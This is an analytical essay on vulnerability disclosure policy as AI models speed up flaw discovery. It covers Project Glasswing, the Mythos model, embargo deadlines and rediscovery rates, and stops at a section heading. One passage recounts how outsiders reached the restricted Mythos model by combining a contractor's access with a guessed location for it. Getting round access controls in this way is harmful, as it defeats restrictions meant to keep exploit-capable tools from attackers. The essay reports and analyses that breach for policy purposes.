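Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL flaw, shows how uneven advance notice can be when nobody has a rule for it. Ben Grubb pieced together who knew what in a timeline for *The Sydney Morning Herald* (2014). Google's engineers found the flaw in March and had a patch for Google's own servers before they told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver websites for other companies, also protected themselves before the announcement on 7 April. Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo and the Linux distributor Ubuntu got no warning, and within a day of the announcement researchers were extracting Yahoo Mail passwords from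 the company's servers. It was reasonable to tell Cloudflare because it could shield many users, but Amazon and Ubuntu could have done the same.

The group told early about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre was chosen more deliberately. Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the group grew to include the main operating-system makers and the largest cloud companies. The volunteers behind FreeBSD, another operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December. Joyent, a smaller cloud provider, was still rushing to respond after the flaws became public, and its technology chief, Bryan Cantrill, complained to *The Wall Street Journal* (2018) that others got a six-month head start.

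The group had planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out on 3 January. Developers had been making large, unusually urgent changes to Linux's public code, and outsiders worked out roughly what the problem was from these changes, without any recipient having to break a promise. When more organisations prepare a fix, there are more signs for others to notice, and the formula doesn't account for this.

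Microsoft has the longest experience of sharing flaws early with a standing group of defenders. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given security firms details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In 2012, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. In 2021, it investigated whether a member had leaked details of flaws in its Exchange e-mail software.

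Another suspected leak came in July 2025, when attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, the day before the patches were due. Members of the programme had received notices over the previous two weeks. The timing suggests that a member was responsible but doesn't prove it, since attackers could have found the flaws themselves. Reuters and Bloomberg reported that August that Microsoft had nevertheless confirmed cutting back what some Chinese firms receive. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government now get a general written description when the patch comes out, instead of sample attack code beforehand.

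One confirmed leak and two suspected ones in 17 years, among at most about a hundred members, is very roughly 0.1% or 0.2% per member per year. The calculation's figure of 0.1% is therefore plausible, although leaks that nobody noticed would raise the rate. Microsoft's response also shows that an operator can adjust what it tells a recipient, and when, without choosing between full notice and none.

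### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Members could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too capable at finding and exploiting flaws to release to the public. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside members. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services make operating systems or run cloud services that others depend on, and NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco make widely used hardware. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects. JPMorganChase, a bank, is the only one that is mainly a software user with much at stake. More than 40 other organisations got access to scan their own systems and open-source code.

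Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most had found hundreds each in their own software. This limits what a single leak could expose, because each partner at first holds its own findings. Many partners are also the vendors of the flawed software, so the people who can fix it know at once.

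The group grew to about 200 organisations in June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors largely missing from the first group. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if attacked, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

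### What members may pass on

At first, the members' agreements restricted what they could tell outsiders. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) reproduces the letter in full. He wrote that members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from sharing critical flaws with other organisations. He wanted large hospitals and utilities with access to Mythos to be able to warn smaller ones that relied on similar software, after some vetting of the recipients.

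Anthropic described the terms differently. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that a spokesperson told Reuters there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. By Anthropic's account, partners had asked for confidentiality before sharing sensitive findings, and some feared that attackers would target them, so the company added protections to the agreements for supplying the model. The two accounts differ mainly on who proposed confidentiality, but they are compatible because a clause in a larger contract can prevent a partner from sharing findings just as well as a separate agreement can.

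The restrictions also can't have covered everything. Mozilla announced in April that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Quartz has reported that US banks with access to Mythos were passing findings to community and regional banks without access.

On 18 May Anthropic confirmed that it was loosening the terms. Partners may now generally say that they belong to Glasswing, and may share its findings, best practices, tools and code with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and other government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. The main limit is that they must follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which Quartz explains as allowing enough time for a patch and leaving out details that would help an attacker. For example, a partner could warn another company's security team about a flaw in a library they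 both use, but shouldn't give a newspaper working attack code while the maintainer is still writing the fix.

Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but the dates make that doubtful. Quartz reports that he sent the letter on 18 May, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Lawmakers and others had already been pressing the company, however, so the objection may have contributed to the change before Amodei received the letter.

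The new terms let each partner decide whether to share, so Gottheimer's large hospital may or may not warn the small one. Anthropic has therefore let its partners choose some of the recipients. It has also given up control over *n*, the number of organisations that know about a flaw. A partner can tell ten others, and unless it keeps a record, nobody can say afterwards how many knew.

### Strangers with access to Mythos

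The first known breach was unauthorized use of the model itself, not a partner passing on a finding. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts how the group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's online location. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

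Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group that gained access reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity work, and there is no sign that it saw any partner's findings, but it could have used the model to find new flaws.

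David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across the member companies probably had access. He thought adding members made a leak even more likely. The leak formula follows the same reasoning, but the breach fits it poorly because the weak point was a supplier to Anthropic, which would have been there even if Glasswing had had five members. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess.

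Suspicion of China came up again in June, when the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group it was or how it got access. Anthropic said that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access when they discussed the restrictions. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the April breach, which Bloomberg supported with documents.

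Anthropic's later rules address the number of people as well as the number of organisations. Since October, Glasswing members have been moving to the highest of three access levels Anthropic offers security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits that level to 25 approved users per organisation and requires background checks and managed devices. The middle level, for professional attack testers, allows 75 users. These caps should reduce *p* for each organisation, though they would not have stopped someone who came in through a contractor.

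### The people left outside

Lack of access causes more problems than a late start. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* raises concerns about schools, hospitals and utilities that can't afford strong defences or that depend on old systems with no patches available. Many may move to services run by the few large companies with early access, which would make those companies even more powerful. European governments, whose access was very limited, asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Even the US Federal Reserve, which helped call an emergency meeting of bank chiefs about Mythos in April, had no access to the model for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

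Letting members share findings doesn't resolve this complaint. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* points out that members still see the findings first and that outsiders depend on a member choosing to tell them. A small water company with no contacts among the members is no better off.

Some of the pressure for wider access came from inside Project Glasswing. Zemlin (2026), who runs the Linux Foundation, one of the launch members, argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that open-source maintainers should get the best tools free, because advanced security had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets and dedicated teams. This is partly about fairness, but it is also more useful to warn maintainers first, because they can fix the flaw for everybody. A rich company that only uses their code can do that only by sending them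 a patch.

The argument for telling only a few defenders is that secrecy requires a small group. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so a general release would have given it to attackers too. Glasswing was meant to give the most important defenders a head start. Organizations outside it also benefit, since a hospital that runs Windows gets Microsoft's fixes for the flaws like any other customer.

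That reply is convincing about the size of the circle but barely addresses who should be in it. Replacing a few of the first 50 members with water companies or makers of hospital software would not have changed *n*, and might have raised *p* only slightly if they met the same security requirements. Anthropic moved in this direction in June. The indirect benefit is real but doesn't reach a hospital whose old equipment can't be updated, and that hospital might have gained the most from a few weeks to disconnect it. Almost anyone would list Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies that can protect many users, but they also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. That overlap is one reason people ask whether a private firm should choose the circle at all.

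The case for restricting the model also weakens with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By October, individual maintainers and independent researchers could apply for the lowest of its three access levels, with a decision normally due in two days. But a secret finding stays dangerous until users have installed the fix, however many people have the model.

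Microsoft's reduced notices suggest a compromise for sharing findings. An operator could tell a hospital that a serious flaw affects a particular product and how to limit the exposure, but leave out the attack code and the faulty line of code. This would reveal less than admitting the hospital to the group that receives full details. It would still carry some risk, because anyone who learns which product to examine can use a capable model to search for the flaw.

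## How long a flaw should stay secret

Even without a leak, attackers can find a secret flaw themselves, and the longer it stays unfixed, the more time they have to do so. An embargo therefore makes sense if other people are unlikely to find the flaw soon, the maintainer needs time to fix it, and publishing early would give attackers information they don't already have.

AI makes it less safe to assume that nobody else will find a flaw, because anyone with a similar model can search the same code. A model can also speed up the fix by drafting a patch, but people still have to test the patch and get it onto users' machines. Early publication has become more dangerous. In a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart found that exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. Silvanovich now considers it a reasonable,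 though imperfect, assumption that attackers need no time at all once a patch is out.

The finder has reason to publish sooner if others are more likely to find the same flaw, but more reason to wait for the fix if attackers work faster.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

If other people find a given flaw at a constant rate of *r* per day, the chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

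Ablon and Bogart give a low estimate of *r*. They had access to more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016, all for flaws with no public patch at the time. Outsiders typically discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such a collection within a year, or 1.4% in 90 days at a constant rate.

If others instead found a third of all flaws within 90 days, the rediscovery rate would be about 28 times as high, and the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 30 days would be about 13%. The table applies both rates to 5,000 flaws, roughly the number that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November 2026.

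| Days of secrecy | Rediscovered at the RAND rate | Rediscovered at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 (0.5%) | 632 (13%) |
| 45 | 36 (0.7%) | 918 (18%) |
| 60 | 48 (1.0%) | 1,184 (24%) |
| 90 | 72 (1.4%) | 1,667 (33%) |

Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 prevents about 48 rediscoveries at the RAND rate and 1,035 at the higher rate. An operator that believed the RAND rate would have little reason to shorten the embargo.

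### What the older studies counted

The 5.7% is a rough estimate because it is a median over one-year periods that varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 7 percentage points. The formula also gives higher figures than Ablon and Bogart found for other periods. Their median for 90-day periods was 0.87%, compared with the formula's 1.4%, and their figure for the full 14 years was 40%, compared with 56%.

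Another of their figures suggests a faster rate. They put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years, so at a constant rate about 13% would die in the first year and 3.5% in the first 90 days. An exploit could also die in other ways, such as when the researcher who found the flaw disclosed it, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched more than 2,600 flaws, mostly in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and in Android, for ones that two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version wrongly counted some automatic duplicates from Google's own testing system as independent discoveries, and the correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.

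The two studies disagree partly because they looked at different people. Herr and colleagues compared researchers who all report to the same vendor. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stock of flaws with those that became public, and they suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and use different techniques. Ablon and Bogart's RAND figure was therefore the better guide to attackers in 2017, but it is less reliable if attackers and defenders now run the same models on the same code.

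The 12.7% can't go straight into the formula because it isn't a yearly rate. Herr and colleagues' findings on timing matter more. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At least 13% of the Android flaws therefore had a second finder within a month, which matches the higher rate in the table. These rediscoveries happened years before language models could find flaws.

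The rate of rediscovery also isn't constant, because people often find the same flaw at nearly the same time. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. At the higher rate in the model, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents 62% of rediscoveries. But if 60% of them happen in the first month, the cut can prevent at most 40%. Such clustering supports fixing flaws within days more than it supports a 30-day deadline.

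### Repeat reports in 2026

On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who handles vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes on AI-found flaws still had any point. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find such a flaw. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat these flaws as already public. Tarreau (2026), a longtime Linux kernel developer who had predicted the end of embargoes months earlier, wrote in the same thread that they "now play against security" because users stay exposed while developers wait.

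Others in the thread gave some evidence. Clemens Lang reported that several independent groups using AI had found the same flaws during the embargo period. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once, while the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. The Linux kernel's security team had received as many as three reports of one issue within two days.

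None of these is a measured rate of rediscovery. Bagnall's figure of a third is a rough impression from one project, and he gave no period for it, so "a third within 90 days" is only an illustration. The kernel's three reports were the most that anyone had seen for a single issue, not an average. Anthropic wrote in November that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, but it gave no number, although it has thousands of reports it could use to calculate one.

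The number of duplicate reports a maintainer receives is also an unreliable estimate of what attackers know. It could be too high because many people who report bugs use similar tools on the same popular projects, so their findings may overlap with each other's far more than with those of a criminal group interested in one company's equipment. It could also be too low, since attackers don't send reports and may already be using a flaw that has been reported only once. Duplicates are still a warning, because if three strangers can find a flaw in two days with ordinary tools, an attacker could too.

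Stanley also worried that flaws could leak less directly. AI companies may train their models on customers' conversations, so a flaw that one person discusses with a chatbot might turn up in its answer to another. Colleagues told Stanley that some business contracts rule out such training, and that new data takes around six months to reach the models, longer than a 90-day embargo. Stanley passed on both points without fully trusting either. Training on conversations can't explain duplicates that arrive on the same day. A simpler explanation is that several people gave the same model the same code.

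Another colleague argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so saying others could repeat one is no different from saying anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. That objection has become much less convincing. By November, the Java4Shell discovery had taken an hour and less than $200 of computing.

The evidence from these mailing lists comes from people using tools that anyone can buy. An operator with a stronger, unreleased model may find flaws that nobody else can find yet. A long embargo would be safest for those flaws, at least until others have comparable models. Tarreau doubts that a stronger model matters much, because he thinks a determined person could get the same results by running a small model several times, only more slowly. If he is right, a flaw found with a stronger model is unlikely to stay secret much longer than any other.

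### What a shorter deadline costs

If shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 doesn't make vendors work faster, every flaw they would have fixed between day 31 and day 90 becomes public before it is fixed. Attackers then learn about all of those flaws, instead of only the fraction they would have found themselves.

The same model shows how much faster vendors would have to fix flaws for a shorter deadline to reduce exposure. Suppose that with a 90-day deadline they fix every flaw on the last day, while with a 30-day deadline they fix some by day 30 and the finder publishes the rest unfixed. The shorter deadline then exposes fewer flaws only if the unfixed share on day 30 is below 1 − e^(−60*r*), the chance of rediscovery between day 30 and day 90. Vendors would have to fix 99% of the flaws within 30 days at the RAND rate, and 76% at the higher rate.

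Vendors fixed about 85% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days. If they could fix the same share within 30 days and the rest by day 90, the shorter deadline would do better at the higher rate and much worse at the RAND rate. But those vendors were mostly companies with paid security staff. Maintainers had patched only 12% of Anthropic's reports by early November, although many of the reports were recent.

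In the model, a flaw that one other person finds counts the same as a flaw that everybody can read about. This makes shorter deadlines look better than they are, because many of the people who find a flaw would report it. The model also leaves out a benefit of publication, which is that users can then protect themselves by switching off the affected feature.

Economists have studied whether deadlines make vendors faster. In a 2008 model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a vendor typically releases a patch later than is best for society because it doesn't bear all of its customers' losses. Whoever sets the disclosure policy can correct this by shortening the protected period. The 2010 estimate by Arora and colleagues fits this theory, though the later reanalysis casts doubt on that estimate. None of this work tested a 30-day deadline on volunteers who already had dozens of other reports.

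Publishing exploit code seems to be a poor way to press companies to fix a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 exploited flaws. When exploit code came out before a patch, criminals got a head start, and companies showed no greater urgency about fixing the problem. A finder can instead threaten to publish a description of the flaw without a working exploit.

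Project Zero asked for views on shorter deadlines from the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They worried most that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a very short deadline would lead vendors to fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones reported by others. And a vendor that knew it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

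Vendors benefit from longer deadlines, but the concern about priorities is well founded, because Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports first. Project Zero accepted enough of these objections to phase in its new limits over more than a year.

### The Linux kernel's rule

The kernel developers went further than any of the operators. In Tarreau's *Documentation* (2026), an e-mail exchange from 6 May, Linus Torvalds proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard tools "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET", and that secrecy only makes bugs harder to deal with. He admitted that the state of his inbox might be influencing him.

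Tarreau thought this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools and knew that the results depended heavily on luck and the user's skill, so someone who had guided the model carefully might have found a flaw that nobody else had. He wanted an exception for people who were fairly confident of that, but he couldn't think how to word it. Most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional, even though duplicate reports showed otherwise.

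Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, supported Torvalds on 8 May but did not want a full reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, made public. Tarreau then proposed a compromise, which became the rule. The Linux kernel instructions, covered in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, now tell anyone who used AI to find a bug that they "must treat it as public". Reporters should describe the bug openly and say that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can then ask for it privately. The instructions don't include the exception Tarreau wanted. Even reporters with valid reasons to think a bug is still secret are told to treat it as public.

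The kernel team treats AI-found bugs as publicly known and releases fixes for them immediately, without the delay of up to 7 or 14 days that other flaws can get. This rule overrides an operator's own deadline, so if Claude finds a kernel bug and Anthropic follows the team's instructions, there is no embargo, even if Anthropic's policy allows one.

Keeping the reproducer private makes an attack harder for people with little skill, but it protects much less against someone who can give the public description to a capable model and ask for an exploit. The rule makes most sense if attackers could have found the bug anyway, and it does the most harm in the rare case that worried Tarreau. It was also meant to spread the work among more people than a small private team has, by using public lists.

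### The deadlines of November 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines within four days of each other. On 13 November Project Zero replaced its 90 + 30 rule with "Full X", under which it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period. It will still tell vendors when it thinks a fix is incomplete, but this no longer affects the publication date. It makes exceptions for flaws attackers are already using, details someone else has published, and vendors that ask for earlier publication. Very occasionally, it will also grant an exception like the one for Spectre and Meltdown.

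Anthropic announced on 16 November that, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, its deadline will fall from 90 days to 30 for critical and high severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are using the flaw, Anthropic aims for 7 days, with a possible 7 more. After a patch comes out, it will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, down from 45. It may shorten this wait if the details are already public, or lengthen it if the patch is hard to install.

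In the table, "serious" means critical or high severity. The days count from the report, and the table leaves out extensions and exceptions.

| Rule | Full details if a fix arrives on day 20 | Publication if no fix arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, until November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
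| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 65 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027, serious flaws | Day 50 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027, other flaws | Day 50 | Day 45 |
| Linux kernel, AI-found bugs | Day 0, without the reproducer | Day 0, without the reproducer |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | No fixed date |

When a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, the details stay private longer under Project Zero's new rule than under the old one. If the fix arrives on day 20, the details now stay private until day 90, but they would have come out on day 50 under the old rule. Users have the rest of the 90 days to install the patch, so a vendor that takes all 90 leaves them no time before the details come out. Anthropic has kept the structure that Project Zero abandoned, with one period for writing the fix and another for installing it.

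Anthropic is also shortening its disclosure deadline faster than Project Zero. It gave about six weeks' notice of the change from 90 days to 30, and for serious flaws it will reach 30 days a year before Project Zero does. Many of its reports go to volunteers, who are less able to speed up their fixes than the large vendors Project Zero deals with. Anthropic offsets this by offering extensions, suggesting patches and agreeing on a pace for large batches of reports, so its 30-day deadline is more flexible than Project Zero's will be.

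The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic didn't say what deadline those findings follow. The exemption could be large, because up to 63% of Anthropic's reports by November might have gone out without human review. A sensible reason for the exemption is that publishing an unverified claim on a fixed date could spread false alarms. But someone else could rediscover a flaw whether or not a person has checked the finding, and kernel developers would treat the same finding as public from the start. Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days for serious findings that had already passed the old deadline.

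OpenAI sets no deadline, though its policy allows it to disclose a flaw if it and the vendor disagree materially about severity or patching. The policy predates most of the evidence on duplicate discoveries. An open-ended embargo suits a flaw that nobody else will find, but at the higher rate in the model, the chance of rediscovery reaches 56% after 180 days. A slow vendor and a patient finder could therefore leave users exposed for a long time.

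### Should severe flaws have shorter deadlines?

Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws. Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity, and Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Ablon and Bogart's data give this some support. None of the traits they tested (type of flaw, platform, kind of source code and class of exploit) clearly predicted how long a flaw stayed secret. But they didn't test severity ratings, and their sample may have been too small to show a difference.

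A more severe flaw has a higher expected harm even if it is no more likely to be discovered, because it would do more damage. A maintainer with ten reports and time for three should start with the most dangerous, and shorter deadlines for severe flaws encourage that. Project Zero has less need to vary its deadlines because it reports only flaws with substantial impact, whereas Anthropic also reports minor ones.

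The drawback is that a maintainer short of time has a reason to argue for a lower severity rating. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who persuades it that a high-severity flaw is really medium gains 15 days. The common disagreement between Claude and the outside reviewers, over whether a flaw is critical or high, doesn't affect the deadline because both ratings get 30 days. Project Zero avoids arguments over severity, which it needs to do if it wants software to run the process.

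### When the fix reveals the flaw

Waiting 30 days after a patch protects users only if attackers don't work out the flaw from the patch. Two Linux cases in spring 2026 give conflicting evidence on this.

Copy Fail was a kernel flaw that let ordinary users take full control of most Linux systems released since 2017. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori, whose colleagues helped with AI-assisted analysis. According to UCLA (2026), the kernel's security team received the report on 23 March, the fix entered the public code on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. A working exploit appeared within a day, and attacks were reported by 30 April.

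The fix had therefore been public for 28 days, and the attacks that UCLA mentions came to light only after publication. Attackers either overlooked the fix or used it without anyone noticing. A delay between the fix and publication is useful only if someone uses it to close the patch gap, and defenders didn't benefit from this one as much as they could have. Techzine reports that nobody had notified the linux-distros list, so the companies that package Linux had no special warning to prepare updates.

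A week later, secrecy lasted only two days after a fix became public. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a pair of related kernel flaws, known as Dirty Frag, under an embargo due to end on 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. A fix for one of them entered the public code on 5 May, and Brad Spengler, a security researcher, said publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, describes reading the fix, recognising what it repaired and building an exploit, which went online on 7 May. SiCk had no contact with anyone inside the embargo and didn't know that Kim planned to publish on 12 May.

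The same day, Kim said that "an unrelated third party" had published the exploit. The Record reported that nobody knew who this was. The linux-distros maintainers asked Kim to publish his own account at once. InfoQ (2026) reports that patches and CVE numbers followed over the next few days. AlmaLinux, a Linux distributor, had test versions with the fixes ready immediately.

SiCk's account shows that at least one exploit came from neither a leak nor an independent discovery, although the episode had looked like one or the other and iTnews's headline called it a parallel discovery. James (2026) thanked SiCk for correcting the record and thought the episode showed how quickly people now get from fixes to exploits. But SiCk doesn't mention using AI, and Copy Fail had just made it clear what to look for, so comparing the two days in this case with the 22 in the RAND data isn't a fair measure of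 how much AI has sped up exploit development.

The two cases suggest that the time from a fix to an attack depends heavily on who is paying attention, which an operator can't know in advance. Project Zero concluded that a waiting period after the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy", and Dirty Frag supports that conclusion. Anthropic's 30-day wait still offers some protection against attackers who need the full explanation, but users can't count on having a month to install the patch.

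Tarreau tries to hide the signs by leaving unneeded details out of the notes that accompany a fix. That wouldn't have stopped SiCk, who worked from the code. Bagnall concluded instead that if a patch makes an exploit easy to build, it becomes more important for everyone to release the patch at the same moment, so there is still a case for coordinating fixes even if the flaw is no longer secret.

The 5 May fix accidentally made another flaw, called Fragnesia, exploitable. In an e-mail that Schaumann (2026) quotes in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim estimated that the new hole existed for about nine days. The fix went in before the embargo collapsed, so the collapse can't have caused the mistake, and one bad patch is weak evidence about patches in general. Still, shorter deadlines leave less time to catch such errors, and under the kernel's own instructions, testing and large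 rollouts are the only valid reasons to hold a fix back.

### Systems that take months to fix

Bagnall pointed out that some of his colleagues seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running private clouds, while their own workstations update curl automatically. A 30-day deadline is reasonable for the workstations, but on the cloud system, the patch's release may only begin a long upgrade.

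Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has no such exception, but it asks vendors of hardware and other slow-moving products to plan ahead in case someone publishes a serious flaw before they are ready. They could, for instance, temporarily disable the faulty part of the code.

Allowing more time leaves the systems with the most at stake exposed for longest, often without their owners knowing, and makes it no less likely that someone else will find the flaw. If a supplier needs six months to produce a fix, a power company that relies on it would gain more from a limited warning, without the attack code, than from six months of silence, as long as the supplier has checked that its suggested workaround blocks the attack.

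## How many reports maintainers can handle

A deadline speeds up a fix only if somebody has time to write it. In many open-source projects, a few volunteers write the fixes, and they receive reports from every operator that scans their code as well as from individual researchers.

### The work behind one report

Seven experienced developers handled curl's security reports in 2025, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). One of them usually replied within an hour. Several then tried to reproduce the problem, questioned the reporter and decided whether it was a security flaw, which took from a few hours to several days. Most reports did not get past this stage. Maintainers also have to check whether they already know about the problem, perhaps from a report that arrived the same week.

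For a real flaw, the team agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a patch. curl's test system runs on public code, so the team had to reveal the fix for a serious flaw about 48 hours before releasing it. Someone also reserved a CVE number and wrote an advisory listing the affected versions and the exact change that introduced the flaw. About a week before the release, the team warned the Linux distributors. Some users can't move to the newest version and need the fix adapted to an older one, which is called backporting. curl keeps a separate line of older releases for them.

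AI has made some of this work much easier. Stenberg recalls in his blog archive, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, that writing code to trigger a flaw used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's job but now takes "just a prompt or two". Models also draft patches, and once curl publishes a fix, outside researchers immediately run their own models on it to look for omissions or similar mistakes.

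A person still has to judge whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, because language models, like many human reporters, are bad at both. curl has so many options that a model can nearly always find some combination that misbehaves, and only someone who knows how people use the software can tell whether it matters. A model can also save the finder hours of writing but produce a long report that takes the maintainer longer to assess. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, and curl now asks reporters, in its disclosure policy, to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice".

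### Twenty-one reports a day, three patches

Two counts that Anthropic published 164 days apart give a rough idea of how far repair has fallen behind discovery.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21.3 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 | +3.2 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18.0 |
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 | +2.4 |

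At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the 4,458, even if Anthropic sent nothing more.

The normal delay between a report and its patch can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws among the 1,596 reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports and excluded others as duplicates.

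Part of the rise may also come from counting more models' findings. In May, Anthropic attributed the flaws to Mythos Preview, while its November count includes flaws found by other Claude models.

Anthropic also misses some fixes. When a project patches a flaw without publishing an advisory, the company has to use Claude to search for the patch. But maintainers would have kept pace with 21 reports a day only if they had made more than five fixes that Anthropic missed for every one it knows about.

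The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic estimated that 530 of the reported flaws were of high or critical severity, and 75 of those (14%) had patches. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 flaws (2%). Maintainers may have prioritized the serious flaws, or they may have had those reports longer. Many of the minor flaws may never need a security patch.

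Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Only 14% had been patched, so that average presumably covers only completed fixes and leaves out the slowest cases.

The load is uneven across projects. curl got 45 reports in one e-mail, and Anthropic is just one of the many finders that write to it. An even spread of 21 reports a day over 680 projects would be about one per project per month, which many teams could manage. The average total per project rose only from 5.7 to 7.5, because Anthropic more than doubled the number of projects it reported to.

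### What happened at curl

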